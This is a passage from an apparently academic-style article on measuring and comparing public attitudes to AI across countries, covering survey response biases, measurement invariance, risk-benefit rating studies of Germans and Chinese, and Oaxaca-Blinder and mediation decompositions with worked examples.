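| United States | 97 | −3 |
| Germany | 78 | −22 |
| Japan | 78 | −22 |

Suppose answering habits explain the whole difference from 100. Then 42 percent of people in India would agree with any statement, and 22 percent of people in Japan would disagree with any statement. If we exclude these people, 64 percent of the remaining Indians (37 out of 58) and 60 percent of the remaining Japanese (47 out of 78) would be excited. The gap between the two countries would shrink from 32 points to 4.

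That is an extreme assumption, because people can have both feelings or neither. One Indian woman told Gallup's interviewers that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and many other participants resisted choosing between the two. Gallup now asks about each feeling separately. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) also treats ambivalence as something a good scale should capture. Across Ipsos's 32 countries, people under 35 are the most likely to be excited (56 percent) and also the most likely to be nervous (52 percent). Their high scores on both questions are more likely to reflect mixed feelings than acquiescence, because acquiescence is usually more common among people with less schooling, and young adults tend to have more schooling than older adults.

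A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking people whether they agree with each of two contradictory statements. A person can be both excited and nervous, but nobody can consistently believe both that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and that it has more drawbacks than benefits. If 30 percent of a country agreed with both statements, at least that many would be agreeing out of habit or inattention. Reversing a statement by inserting "not" works less well, because people who read quickly miss it.

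Acquiescence explains much less of the gap between China and the United States. If we apply the same extreme assumption to the question about benefits and drawbacks, the Chinese figure falls from 85 to 81 percent and the American one rises from 38 to 39. For acquiescence alone to explain the whole gap, about three quarters of Chinese respondents would have to agree with everything. They would all have said they were both excited and nervous, so the Chinese percentages for those two answers would add up to at least 150, but they add up to 123.

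### Different uses of the same scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, some people choose the ends only in extreme cases, while others choose them freely. Survey researchers have often found a preference for the middle in East Asia, especially Japan. In Pew's poll, more than half of Japanese and South Koreans chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which may partly reflect this preference. But more than half of Germans chose it too, so a regional habit may not fully explain the result.

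Balanced statements don't help here, because someone who avoids the ends of the scale avoids both ends. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), the political scientist Gary King and colleagues Murray, Salomon and Tandon proposed asking people to rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate imaginary characters described in a few short passages, called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate the characters show how each person uses the scale.

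In an invented example, three respondents rate how worried three characters are about AI, and how worried they are themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Lina never thinks about AI. Marco worries about it some weeks and has asked a colleague about retraining. Nora lies awake over it most nights.

| Respondent | Self | Lina | Marco | Nora | Position among the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
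| Osaka | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Level with Marco |
| Delhi | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Level with Marco |
| Chicago | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Between Marco and Nora |

On the raw scores, the respondent in Delhi is the most worried and the one in Osaka the least. To rescale the scores, we replace each one with the respondent's position relative to the characters. Three characters give seven possible positions, from "less worried than Lina" (1) to "more worried than Nora" (7). On this scale, the respondents in Osaka and Delhi are tied at 4, and the one in Chicago is the most worried, at 5.

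King and colleagues tried the method on a question about how much say people have in their government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexicans did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the order, and many Chinese respondents placed themselves below the imaginary character with the least say.

The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves and the characters, and that people everywhere understand the characters in the same way. The first assumption fails if people conceal their own opinions, since someone who hides a worry about AI can still rate Nora honestly. The second could fail for Marco, because asking about retraining may seem desperate in a country where people keep one employer for life, but ordinary where they change jobs every two years.

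### Answering under an authoritarian government

People in China have a reason to conceal some opinions. The government promotes AI as a national project, so a respondent might feel that criticizing AI is close to criticizing the government.

A list experiment lets people express such an opinion without revealing it. The pollster randomly splits the sample in two. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is letting AI develop too fast". If the first half reports 1.9 true statements on average and the second half 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell who agrees with it unless someone reports that all five are true, so the pollster should choose harmless statements that are rarely all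 true of the same person. If only 15 percent agree when the pollster asks directly, about 25 percent of people are hiding their view.

With 1,000 respondents and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of about 1), this method has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. A pollster would need a much larger sample to detect modest concealment.

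*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used the method in an online survey. Measured support for the Chinese regime was about 25 points higher with direct questions than with the lists. There seems to be no comparable experiment on Chinese opinions of AI. A question about AI products is surely less sensitive than one about the regime, and even if people inflated their answers as much, correcting for it would lower the Chinese figure from 85 to about 60 percent, still well above the American one.

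About half of Chinese workers tell Ipsos that AI will probably replace their job, so Chinese respondents do sometimes give gloomy answers. Political fear is also a poor explanation for the optimism of other Asian countries, since South Koreans live in a democracy and are excited about AI too.

### Tests of measurement invariance

When a survey has several questions on the same subject, statisticians can check whether they work the same way in each country. The usual model treats each answer as

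answer = τ + λ × attitude + noise

where the attitude is a person's underlying view of AI, λ (the loading) is how far the answer rises when the attitude improves by one unit, and τ (the intercept) is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give. Measurement invariance comes in levels, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to match across countries | What researchers can then compare |
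|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | Whether people organize the subject in a similar way |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How strongly the attitude goes with age, trust or anything else |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Average attitudes |

Metric invariance without scalar invariance is like having one thermometer in Celsius and another in Kelvin. A rise of five degrees means the same on both, but their readings can't be compared directly. Researchers test for metric invariance by forcing the loadings to be equal across countries, and for scalar invariance by forcing the intercepts to be equal as well. At each step, they check how much worse the model fits.

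Talik and colleagues did this for the AIAS-4 with 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. Answers to the four statements were correlated in all three countries, and the loadings matched across countries for three of the statements. The exception was the statement about humanity, which has the double wording in Polish. They attribute this to cultural differences over what is good for humanity, though the translation may have contributed. Scalar invariance failed. When they forced the intercepts to be equal, the CFI, a standard index of fit, fell by 0.025, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.010.

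Poles gave a higher average score than Britons to the statement that AI would improve their lives (5.35 against 5.06 on a ten-point scale), but a lower one to the statement that they would use it (5.83 against 6.19), so which public has the better opinion of AI depends on the statement chosen. If answers from Poland and Britain are this hard to compare, answers from India and Germany are probably no easier.

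Tests that include China have had similar results. The ATAI, a five-statement scale of acceptance and fear of AI, passed at the metric level and failed at the scalar level in samples of 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom. Most of the Germans were students, and many of the Chinese came from a technological university. The statement that AI will cause many job losses was only weakly linked to fear, and the link was weakest in China. Pollsters who assume that people who expect job losses are afraid of AI will therefore misread some Chinese respondents.

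*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military uses of AI. Its measure of support reached metric invariance, but scalar invariance failed for one factor and was borderline for two others.

Many newer studies don't test whether answers can be compared across countries. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which has separate positive and negative parts, now exists in several languages. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) found the same two parts among 644 people, and *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025) found them among 3,689 Japanese people after dropping one statement. Both results show that the scale works within a country, but not that a score of 4 means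 the same thing in Spain and Japan. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a different scale for invariance, but between men and women and between academic disciplines at Chinese universities. *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* (Novotny, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging first tests of a six-question scale in Germany and the United States, but comparisons between those two countries were never the main concern.

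Some researchers compare countries' average scores without evidence that the scale measures the same thing in each country. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports more positive attitudes to AI in Germany than in Serbia, but cautions that nobody had tested the scale for invariance between the two.

Exact scalar invariance is very hard to achieve across dozens of countries. A newer technique called alignment allows small departures from it and looks for the few questions and countries where the departures are large. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies alignment to trust in scientists and identifies Finland and Ukraine on whether scientists are expert, and Finland and Italy on whether they are intelligent. Countries can therefore look similar on most of a scale and still differ on one question.

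Passing the scalar test would not rule out acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. All four AIAS-4 statements favor AI, so if respondents in one country agreed slightly more with each of them out of habit, they would appear to have a more positive attitude toward AI, and the model would still fit. Detecting the habit would require statements both for and against AI.

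The test also needs several questions, and the figures of 85 and 38 percent come from only one, so nobody can apply it to them. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which combines surveys from 155 countries, suggests also checking whether different survey programs give similar results for the same country. They often don't, much as Ipsos and Pew differ on Indonesia.

### Which comparisons survive

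The gap between China and the United States is too large for acquiescence alone to explain, and it would remain even if Chinese respondents were as guarded about AI as they are about the regime. But the surveys compare only people whom online panels reach, and the exact size of the gap means little. Differences in answering habits could explain almost all of the gap in excitement between India and Japan. Rankings of countries a few points apart are not worth interpreting.

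Changes over time within a country are safer to interpret than differences between countries, because the way people in a country answer surveys probably doesn't change much in a year. For instance, a growing tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain India's recent jump in nervousness, because it would have raised excitement by a similar amount, and excitement barely moved. But a change in who is on the panel could still produce a misleading trend.

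Comparisons between groups within a country also rely on weaker assumptions about how people answer a question, as *What Societies Are Polarized About* points out. In Pew's poll, concern about AI rose with age far more steeply in Greece than in the United States. A general difference in how Greeks and Americans answer questions couldn't produce that contrast unless it also varied between young and old.

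The same applies to connections between attitudes, for which metric invariance is sufficient. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analyzed 40,960 answers from 24 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was among the leading predictors of a favorable answer in every country. Their checks don't establish that the question works the same way in every language, but the pattern doesn't depend on comparing the countries' averages. However, a person who habitually picks high numbers will pick them for both science and AI, and this habit alone can make the two attitudes appear connected.

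People can also rank things in the same order while using different parts of the scale. If Germans rate every harm from AI as less likely than Brazilians do, the reason may be a general tendency to give high or low ratings. That tendency can't explain a difference in order, such as Germans rating surveillance as more likely than job losses while Brazilians rate job losses as more likely.

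## Surveys that ask about likelihood, harm, benefit and value separately

In July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, researchers at Google and Ipsos asked 10,005 people in eight countries how AI would affect society in the long term. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 1 or 2 percent of respondents in each country expected little effect. Countries differed much more on whether the effect would be good. The share who expected AI to be mostly good for society ranged from 18 percent in Australia and France to 51 percent in India.

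In every country except India, the most popular answer was that AI could turn out good or bad depending on what happens, which may reflect doubts about the technology or about the people in charge of it. Only 31 percent of Indians expected AI to leave them with less privacy, compared with at least 50 percent of respondents in each of the other countries. Part of India's optimism may therefore come from expecting less harm, although Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian survey panels are especially prone to socially desirable answers. Indians may also mind losing privacy less than Australians do, but the question measured only whether people expected to lose it.

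### Four ratings of the same event

The usual model for surveys that ask several questions about the same event comes from the psychology of risk. Engineers often define a risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. In the late 1970s, the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein instead asked ordinary people to rate technologies on simple scales, to study how threatening each one seemed. Researchers have since applied this psychometric approach to nuclear power, gene technology and climate change. It suits new technologies because respondents don't have to supply probabilities that even experts can't estimate.

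Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany adapted the approach to AI. Because AI has too many uses for a single rating to mean much, they wrote 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do or be in ten years, from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rates a random 15 scenarios on four six-point scales: how likely the scenario is, how risky it would be for the participant personally, how useful it would be, and, assuming it has come true, how negative or positive it is. The researchers call the last rating value. They convert the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about the risk to society, but dropped the question because the answers were nearly the same as for personal risk.

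In the earlier model's terms, the likelihood rating is close to a capability forecast, c, when the scenario is that AI flies airplanes. When the scenario is that AI destroys many jobs, the rating combines the capability forecast with a harm expectation, like the Ipsos question about being replaced at work. The value rating is a net evaluation of one scenario, and participants' forecasts shouldn't affect it because they assume that the scenario happens. The design can therefore separate forecasts from everything else, but it can't fully separate harm expectations, h, from values, w_h, because the risk rating still mixes them. This makes the risk rating harder to interpret.

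### Germans and Chinese on 71 scenarios

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare 52 German and 60 Chinese participants. These were convenience samples. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants had a degree, and the median ages were 25 and 28.

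| Average rating (−100 to +100) | China | Germany | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +11.9 | +22.2 | .102 |
| Risk | +3.5 | +18.4 | .021 |
| Benefit | +21.5 | +7.1 | .012 |
| Value | +19.7 | −11.9 | below .001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two populations were the same, and researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below .05. By that standard, the two groups differed on risk, benefit and value, but not on likelihood. The gap in value was by far the largest, at 32 points. The Germans expected more from AI over the next ten years than the Chinese did, though not significantly more, so low expectations don't explain their lower opinion of it.

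This does not show that the two groups have the same forecasts, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Based on the p-value, the true German average could be anywhere from about 2 points below the Chinese one to about 23 points above it. Large differences on individual forecasts also partly cancel out in the averages. The Germans thought it likely that AI would favor certain groups (+63), while the Chinese thought it unlikely (−23). The Germans were also much surer that AI would make decisions about hiring and loans, and the Chinese were surer that it would improve relationships and make society more sustainable.

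Only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each scenario, so a gap of up to roughly 45 points on one scenario could easily be chance. But 16 of the 71 gaps in likelihood are larger than that, and chance alone would produce about four. Germans and Chinese probably expect different things from AI, even if they expect a similar amount of it. In several of the German forecasts, AI decides who gets a job or a loan, and people who expect that have an obvious reason to like AI less.

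Some scenarios show what the method could reveal with larger samples. Chinese and German participants gave similar ratings for the likelihood that AI will prevent crimes (+26 in China, +33 in Germany) and for its usefulness (+41 and +42). But the Chinese participants saw little risk in it (−11), while the Germans saw a lot (+50) and valued it less. The two groups agreed fairly well on the likelihood (+64 and +56) and risk (+23 and +28) of AI supervising people's behavior in public, yet the Chinese participants were neutral about it (+3) and the Germans disliked it (−28). The Germans also saw it as less useful, which accounts for some of that difference.

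### Whether Germans are simply more afraid of risk

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each contribute to value. For each country, they fitted an equation to the average ratings of the 71 scenarios. With ratings from −1 to +1, and leaving out a small term that made no significant difference, the results were:

China: value = 0.103 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Germany: value = −0.103 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

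Among Chinese respondents, an extra point of risk offsets 0.96 points of benefit (0.463 / 0.484), compared with 0.47 points among German respondents. Risk therefore counts for less relative to benefit among the Germans, whereas we would expect it to count for more if they disliked AI because they were more risk-averse.

The weights are imprecise, though. The two countries' risk weights differ by only about one standard error and their benefit weights by less than two, so there is no sign that Germans weigh risk more heavily, but also no strong evidence that they weigh it less. Risk aversion could also affect the risk ratings themselves. A German who dreads surveillance will give it a high risk rating, so the rating already includes that dread before the weights are estimated.

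The first number in each equation, which is the value people give to a scenario they consider neutral on both risk and benefit, matters more than the weights. It is about +10 for the Chinese and −10 for the Germans. The 20.6-point difference is about two thirds of the whole gap in value. (The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition does this kind of accounting more formally.) Most of the gap therefore comes from something the risk and benefit ratings don't capture. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government, which they did not measure. It could also be a concern such as fairness or dignity, which people may not consider a personal risk or a matter of usefulness.

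A habit of choosing high numbers is a less likely explanation, because it would have raised all four Chinese averages, and the Chinese participants rated likelihood and risk lower than the Germans did. Although the two groups gave very different ratings to particular things AI might do, they hardly differed on the GAAIS, which measures general attitudes to AI. Their scores on its positive part were 4.34 in China and 4.32 in Germany, and the difference on the negative part fell just short of significance.

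### When liking comes first

The main objection to all these ratings is that they may reflect how much people like AI, a tendency known as the affect heuristic. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is, although a powerful AI system could be both very useful and very dangerous. In an experiment that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, people who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had read nothing new about the risks.

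The Chinese and German participants show the same pattern. People who gave higher risk ratings tended to give lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −.50 in China and −.34 in Germany. Suppose the Chinese participants feel warmer toward AI, for whatever reason. That feeling would lower their risk ratings and raise their benefit and value ratings, which are the three significant differences in the table. The gap in risk would then result from the gap in net evaluation, and correcting beliefs about harm would do little to close it.

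Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that risk and benefit ratings together explained 96.4 percent of the variation in value ratings across 71 scenarios. Respondents may have weighed risks against benefits very consistently, but the figure would also be high if they had one feeling about each scenario and reported it in all three ratings. Likelihood ratings had no significant relation to value ratings, so they seem to measure something else.

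Some of the ratings are hard to take literally. Participants were supposed to judge risk as if the scenario had come true, which should put "destroys humanity" at the top of the scale. The Germans in the small sample gave it −21 and the Chinese +14. Presumably many of them rated it lower because they didn't think it would happen, though the separate questions were meant to keep forecasts out of the harm ratings. On value, the Chinese average was −5, close to neutral. That number may come from a dozen people clicking quickly through one-line statements, so it doesn't show that Chinese people are relaxed about extinction.

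Even beliefs about what a machine can do may depend on whether people like it. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares how roughly 600 people in China, Europe and the United States judged three kinds of traffic surveillance: conventional, AI-enhanced, and AI-enhanced with public shaming of offenders. Chinese respondents rated the AI version's capability at 5.03, compared with 4.18 in Europe and 4.08 in the United States, which looks like a difference in beliefs about the technology. Adding public shaming lowered the capability rating to 3.74 in Europe and 3.76 in the United States, but only to 4.89 in China. Shaming offenders doesn't make a camera worse at detecting violations. The Europeans and Americans probably disapproved of the shaming, and their disapproval seems to have lowered their ratings of the system's capability.

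### Experts and the public in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) used the same 71 scenarios to compare 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, and found a gap between the two groups.

| | Experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
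| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Weight on risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight on benefit | +0.623 | +0.703 |

All four average ratings differ significantly here. The gap in likelihood is 12.5 points, only slightly larger than the 10.3 points between the Germans and the Chinese, but with eleven times as many participants it is clearly not due to chance. The lack of a significant difference in the smaller study is therefore weak evidence that Germans and Chinese agree about likelihood.

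The experts expected more from AI, saw less risk and more benefit in it, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. In the experts' equation, one point of risk offsets 0.31 points of benefit, compared with 0.51 for the public. Teaching the public what experts know might therefore change its likelihood ratings but leave much of the disagreement in place. The two groups differed in more than expertise. Over three quarters of the experts were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public.

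The experts' ratings of risk and benefit were also less strongly correlated (−.30, compared with −.64 among the public), so a general liking or disliking of AI may have influenced their ratings less. If knowledge is the reason, the method will work worst in countries where few people have heard much about AI. Even the experts were inconsistent about extinction, however, rating the risk of AI destroying humanity at +31 and the risk of AI knowing everything about them at +74. The public's ratings were +42 and +61.

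This survey also shows how much the comparison with China depends on which Germans take part. The young, educated Germans in the first study gave the scenarios an average risk of 18 points, while the German public gave them 35. That difference is as large as the one between the German and Chinese samples. On likelihood, the German public (+12.7) is almost level with the Chinese participants (+11.9). The gap in value depends less on the choice of German sample, which moves the German figure by only 8 points, compared with the 32 that separate it from the Chinese one.

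The finding about risk aversion weakens but doesn't disappear. When Brauner and colleagues fitted their equation to the German public's average ratings of the scenarios, one point of risk canceled about 0.71 points of benefit. That is halfway between the 0.47 in the small German sample and the 0.96 in the Chinese one, although the analyses may have scaled the ratings slightly differently.

### Fear and acceptance

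Several larger studies split attitudes to AI in other ways. Sindermann, Sha and colleagues developed the ATAI scale, which measures acceptance and fear of AI. When they later gave it to 367 Germans and 879 Chinese, acceptance was much higher in China, but fear did not differ significantly. An earlier comparison had found both lower acceptance and more fear in Germany, but the difference in fear was smaller. If the later result is right, Chinese people are more hopeful about AI than Germans without being less afraid of it, and the explanation probably lies in the benefits they expect.

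That conclusion is tentative because the ATAI failed the scalar test, responses to its three fear statements were poorly correlated in the Chinese sample, and most of the Chinese participants were students. In the scenario study, the gaps in risk and benefit were about equal.

Globig and colleagues (2024) measured how far people in different countries think generative AI falls short of the outcomes they want. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people generally felt that it fell short, and those in Western countries saw a larger shortfall than those in Eastern ones. Respondents judge AI against their own wishes, so a Canadian who sees a larger shortfall than a Korean does may want more from AI or may think that it delivers less.

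*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. Participants first rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence. They then rated how far AI could display those traits at its full potential, and finally how much they would fear AI in each job. The first ratings are close to values, since they concern what people demand of, for example, a judge. The second are beliefs about AI's capability, but they don't specify when AI would reach it.

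Dong and colleagues predicted and found that people fear AI in a job to the extent that its potential falls short of what the job requires. The same model also predicted differences between countries. People in one country may fear AI judges more than people in another because they demand more fairness from judges or because they think AI is less capable of it, and both factors contributed. People in almost every country feared AI most as a judge and least as a journalist, according to heise online's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions*.

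The ranking of countries only partly matches the polls. The German science news service idw lists India, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the more fearful countries and Japan, China and Turkey among the less fearful. The American and Chinese results are familiar from the polls. India's result fits the high nervousness that Ipsos found there, though it is surprising given the country's enthusiasm for AI. It could also arise if Indian respondents tend to choose high numbers. That would raise their fear ratings but leave the difference between their ratings of what a job requires and what AI can offer about the same, because both would rise.

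The affect heuristic is a problem here too, because someone who recoils from the idea of a robot priest may conclude from that reaction that AI can't be sincere. Whether a machine could ever be sincere also depends partly on what sincerity is, which no forecast of AI progress would settle.

None of these surveys asks how sure people are of their answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of attitudes to regulation, asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk for society, and separately how predictable its consequences are. The second question could help separate people who call AI a risk because they expect it to do harm from those who call it a risk only because they think nobody can tell what it will do.

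Countries may matter less than all this suggests. S. Wang (2025) surveyed 20 countries and compared the effects of personal characteristics with those of national culture, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, personal characteristics explained most of the differences in attitudes, and men, younger people and the better educated were more positive about AI.

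This is compatible with very large gaps between countries. If a poll of equal numbers of Chinese and Americans produced Ipsos's figures of 85 and 38 percent, nationality would account for only about 23 percent of the variation in individual answers, because people within each country also disagree a lot. Age can't explain why the Chinese are keener on AI than Americans either, because China's population is not much younger.

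## Statistical methods for splitting a gap between countries

Age can explain a difference in attitudes between two populations only if the populations differ in age and age matters for the attitude. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each turned this idea into a formula for studying differences in pay. Men might earn more than women because they have more years of experience, or because employers pay them more for each year. The same arithmetic works for attitudes if we replace experience with beliefs about AI, and pay with a person's overall opinion of AI.

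### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Suppose a pollster asks people in countries A and B how likely some harm from AI is (X) and what they think of AI overall (Y), and then fits a straight line to the answers in each country:

Y = α_A + β_A·X in country A

Y = α_B + β_B·X in country B

The slope β is how much opinion changes with each extra point of X, and the intercept α is the opinion of someone who answers zero. A line fitted by least squares always passes through the averages, so Ȳ_A = α_A + β_A·X̄_A, and likewise for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

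Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B = β_A·X̄_A − β_B·X̄_B + (α_A − α_B)

Now add and subtract β_B·X̄_A, which combines A's beliefs with B's slope, and rearrange:

Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B = (X̄_A − X̄_B)·β_B + X̄_A·(β_A − β_B) + (α_A − α_B)

The first term is the part of the gap due to different beliefs. The second is the part due to weighing those beliefs differently, which is the closest statistical proxy for a difference in values. The last is the difference in intercepts. Many textbooks don't write it as a separate term because they treat the intercept as one more β, on an X that equals 1 for everybody.

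Here is an invented example with three respondents per country, who answer both questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Likelihood of harm (X) | Opinion of AI (Y) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 (average 3) | 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 (average 6.5) | Y = 8 − 0.5X |
| B | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 4, 2, 0 (average 2) | Y = 8 − X |

The gap in opinion is 4.5 points. Different beliefs account for (3 − 6) × (−1) = 3 points, and different weights account for 3 × (−0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The intercepts are equal, so these two parts make up the whole gap, and two thirds of the disagreement seems to be about how likely the harm is.

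### The reference country

We could equally have added and subtracted β_A·X̄_B. Beliefs then account for (3 − 6) × (−0.5) = 1.5 points and weights for 6 × 0.5 = 3 points, so two thirds of the disagreement now seems to be about values.

The share of the gap due to beliefs depends on which country is the starting point, and both answers are correct. If people in B came to think the harm as unlikely as people in A do, but still minded it as much as they do now, their average opinion would rise from 2 to 5, closing 3 points of the 4.5-point gap. If people in A came to think the harm as likely as people in B do, their average would fall from 6.5 to 5, closing only 1.5 points. Measured from A, beliefs alone account for 1.5 points, and weights (how much people mind the harm) alone account for another 1.5. The remaining 1.5 exists only because people in B both expect the harm more and mind it more,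 and no calculation can determine whether it belongs to beliefs or weights.

Changing the reference group can even reverse the sign of a component. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, the men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, although that figure was not clearly different from zero. Across 139 subsets of patients, they found at least one reversed sign in 27 using ordinary linear regression and in 76 using a neural network, though only a minority of these were statistically significant. They recommend always reporting the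 results with each group as the reference.

Some researchers avoid choosing a reference country by fitting one line to both groups together. Giesecke and Jann warn in *Decomposition methods* that this moves some of the unexplained difference into the explained part. In the invented data, a single line through all six respondents has a slope of −1.09, steeper than the line in either country, because it also reflects the difference between the countries. With this line, beliefs explain 3.3 points of the gap, more than with either country's line.

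### The zero point

The second term also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the pollster had asked how likely the harm is *not* to happen, and everyone had answered consistently, so that a 3 became a 7. The lines become Y = 3 + 0.5X in A and Y = −2 + X in B. Different beliefs still account for 3 points, but the weights now account for 7 × (0.5 − 1) = −3.5, and the intercepts for +5. Different weights now appear to narrow the gap, when before they appeared to widen it, even though nobody has changed their mind. Of the last two terms, only the sum, 1.5, stays the same.

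Separating weights from starting points means very little on an agreement scale from 1 to 5, because the scale has no meaningful zero. A probability of harm at least has one, since a person who answers 0 thinks the harm is impossible.

The earlier German and Chinese ratings of 71 AI scenarios show both problems in real data. Putting the published averages and equations into the formula gives the following split of the gap in value, in points on the scale from −100 to +100. (The equations reproduce 31 of the 32 points.)

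| | German reference | Chinese reference |
|---|---|---|
| Different ratings of risk and benefit | 15 | 14 |
| Different weights on them | −5 | −4 |
| Different starting points | 21 | 21 |

The choice of reference hardly affects the result here, but the choice of zero point does. If zero means the bottom of the scale instead of "neutral", the German column changes to 15, −41 and 56. So the estimate that starting points account for two thirds of this gap depends on treating neutral as zero. The estimate that different ratings of risk and benefit account for about half of the gap is more robust, although those ratings may partly reflect how much people already like AI.

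### Why a slope is a poor measure of values

Even with a well-chosen zero point, β is only a proxy for values. In the formula V = c × (b·w_b − h·w_h), the slope of V on the chance of harm is −c·w_h, which combines how much people mind the harm (w_h) with how likely they think capable AI is to arrive (c). The slope in country B could be twice as steep as in country A because people in B mind the harm twice as much, or because they think the AI capable of causing it is twice as likely to arrive.

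Careless answers can also distort the split. If half the variation in A's answers about harm were noise, the fitted slope in A would be half the true one. People in A would then appear to care less about the harm when they had only paid less attention to the survey. The 1.5 points attributed to different weights would come from a difference in starting points.

### A decomposition of AI use

The closest published example, *Embracing gen AI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026), compares use of AI rather than attitudes. In the 2024 surveys it uses, 36.4 percent of Americans and 31.0 percent of Italians had used generative AI in the past year. Americans are younger and twice as likely to have a degree. Applying Italian usage rates to these and other demographic differences predicts a gap of 10.1 points, almost double the actual 5.4. The remaining −4.7 points mean that Italians, on the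 whole, used AI more than Americans with similar demographics.

The result again depends on which country's usage rates serve as the reference. For age alone, the published figures imply that America's younger population accounts for about 4.7 points at Italian usage rates and 1.8 at American ones. The estimates differ because 63 percent of Italians under 40 had used generative AI, compared with 47 percent of Americans that age.

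How much people use AI is a poor guide to their opinion of it. The Italians used AI less but were more optimistic about its effects on their well-being and finances. To split a gap in opinion, researchers would have to replace age and education in Loschiavo and colleagues' formula with beliefs.

### Mediation analysis

The decomposition is only accounting, and it doesn't show that beliefs cause opinions. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through something in between, such as how much of a country's effect on opinion passes through beliefs. Let C be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. The researcher fits two equations:

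X = i + p·C

Y = j + q·X + r·C

Here p is the difference in beliefs between the countries, q is the effect of beliefs on opinion among people in the same country, and r is the country's direct effect on opinion. The whole gap is p·q + r, where p·q is the part that passes through beliefs. This is the Oaxaca-Blinder split again, with the same slope for both countries.

To interpret p·q causally, we have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both beliefs and opinions. Suppose some people are fonder of technology than others, and each point of fondness raises both the benefits they expect from AI and their opinion of it by one point. Expected benefits also vary just as much for unrelated reasons, but do not themselves affect opinion. If people in A are 2 points fonder of technology on average, they will expect 2 points more benefit and have an opinion 2 points higher. Within each country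 the slope q will be 0.5, because fondness accounts for half the variation in expected benefits. The researcher will conclude that 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, or half the gap, passes through expected benefits, although none of it does.

Measuring fondness and adding it to the equations would only partly solve the problem. The usual methods also assume that country doesn't influence anything that affects both beliefs and opinions. That is hard to accept when national schools, newspapers and employers shape so much of what people think about technology.

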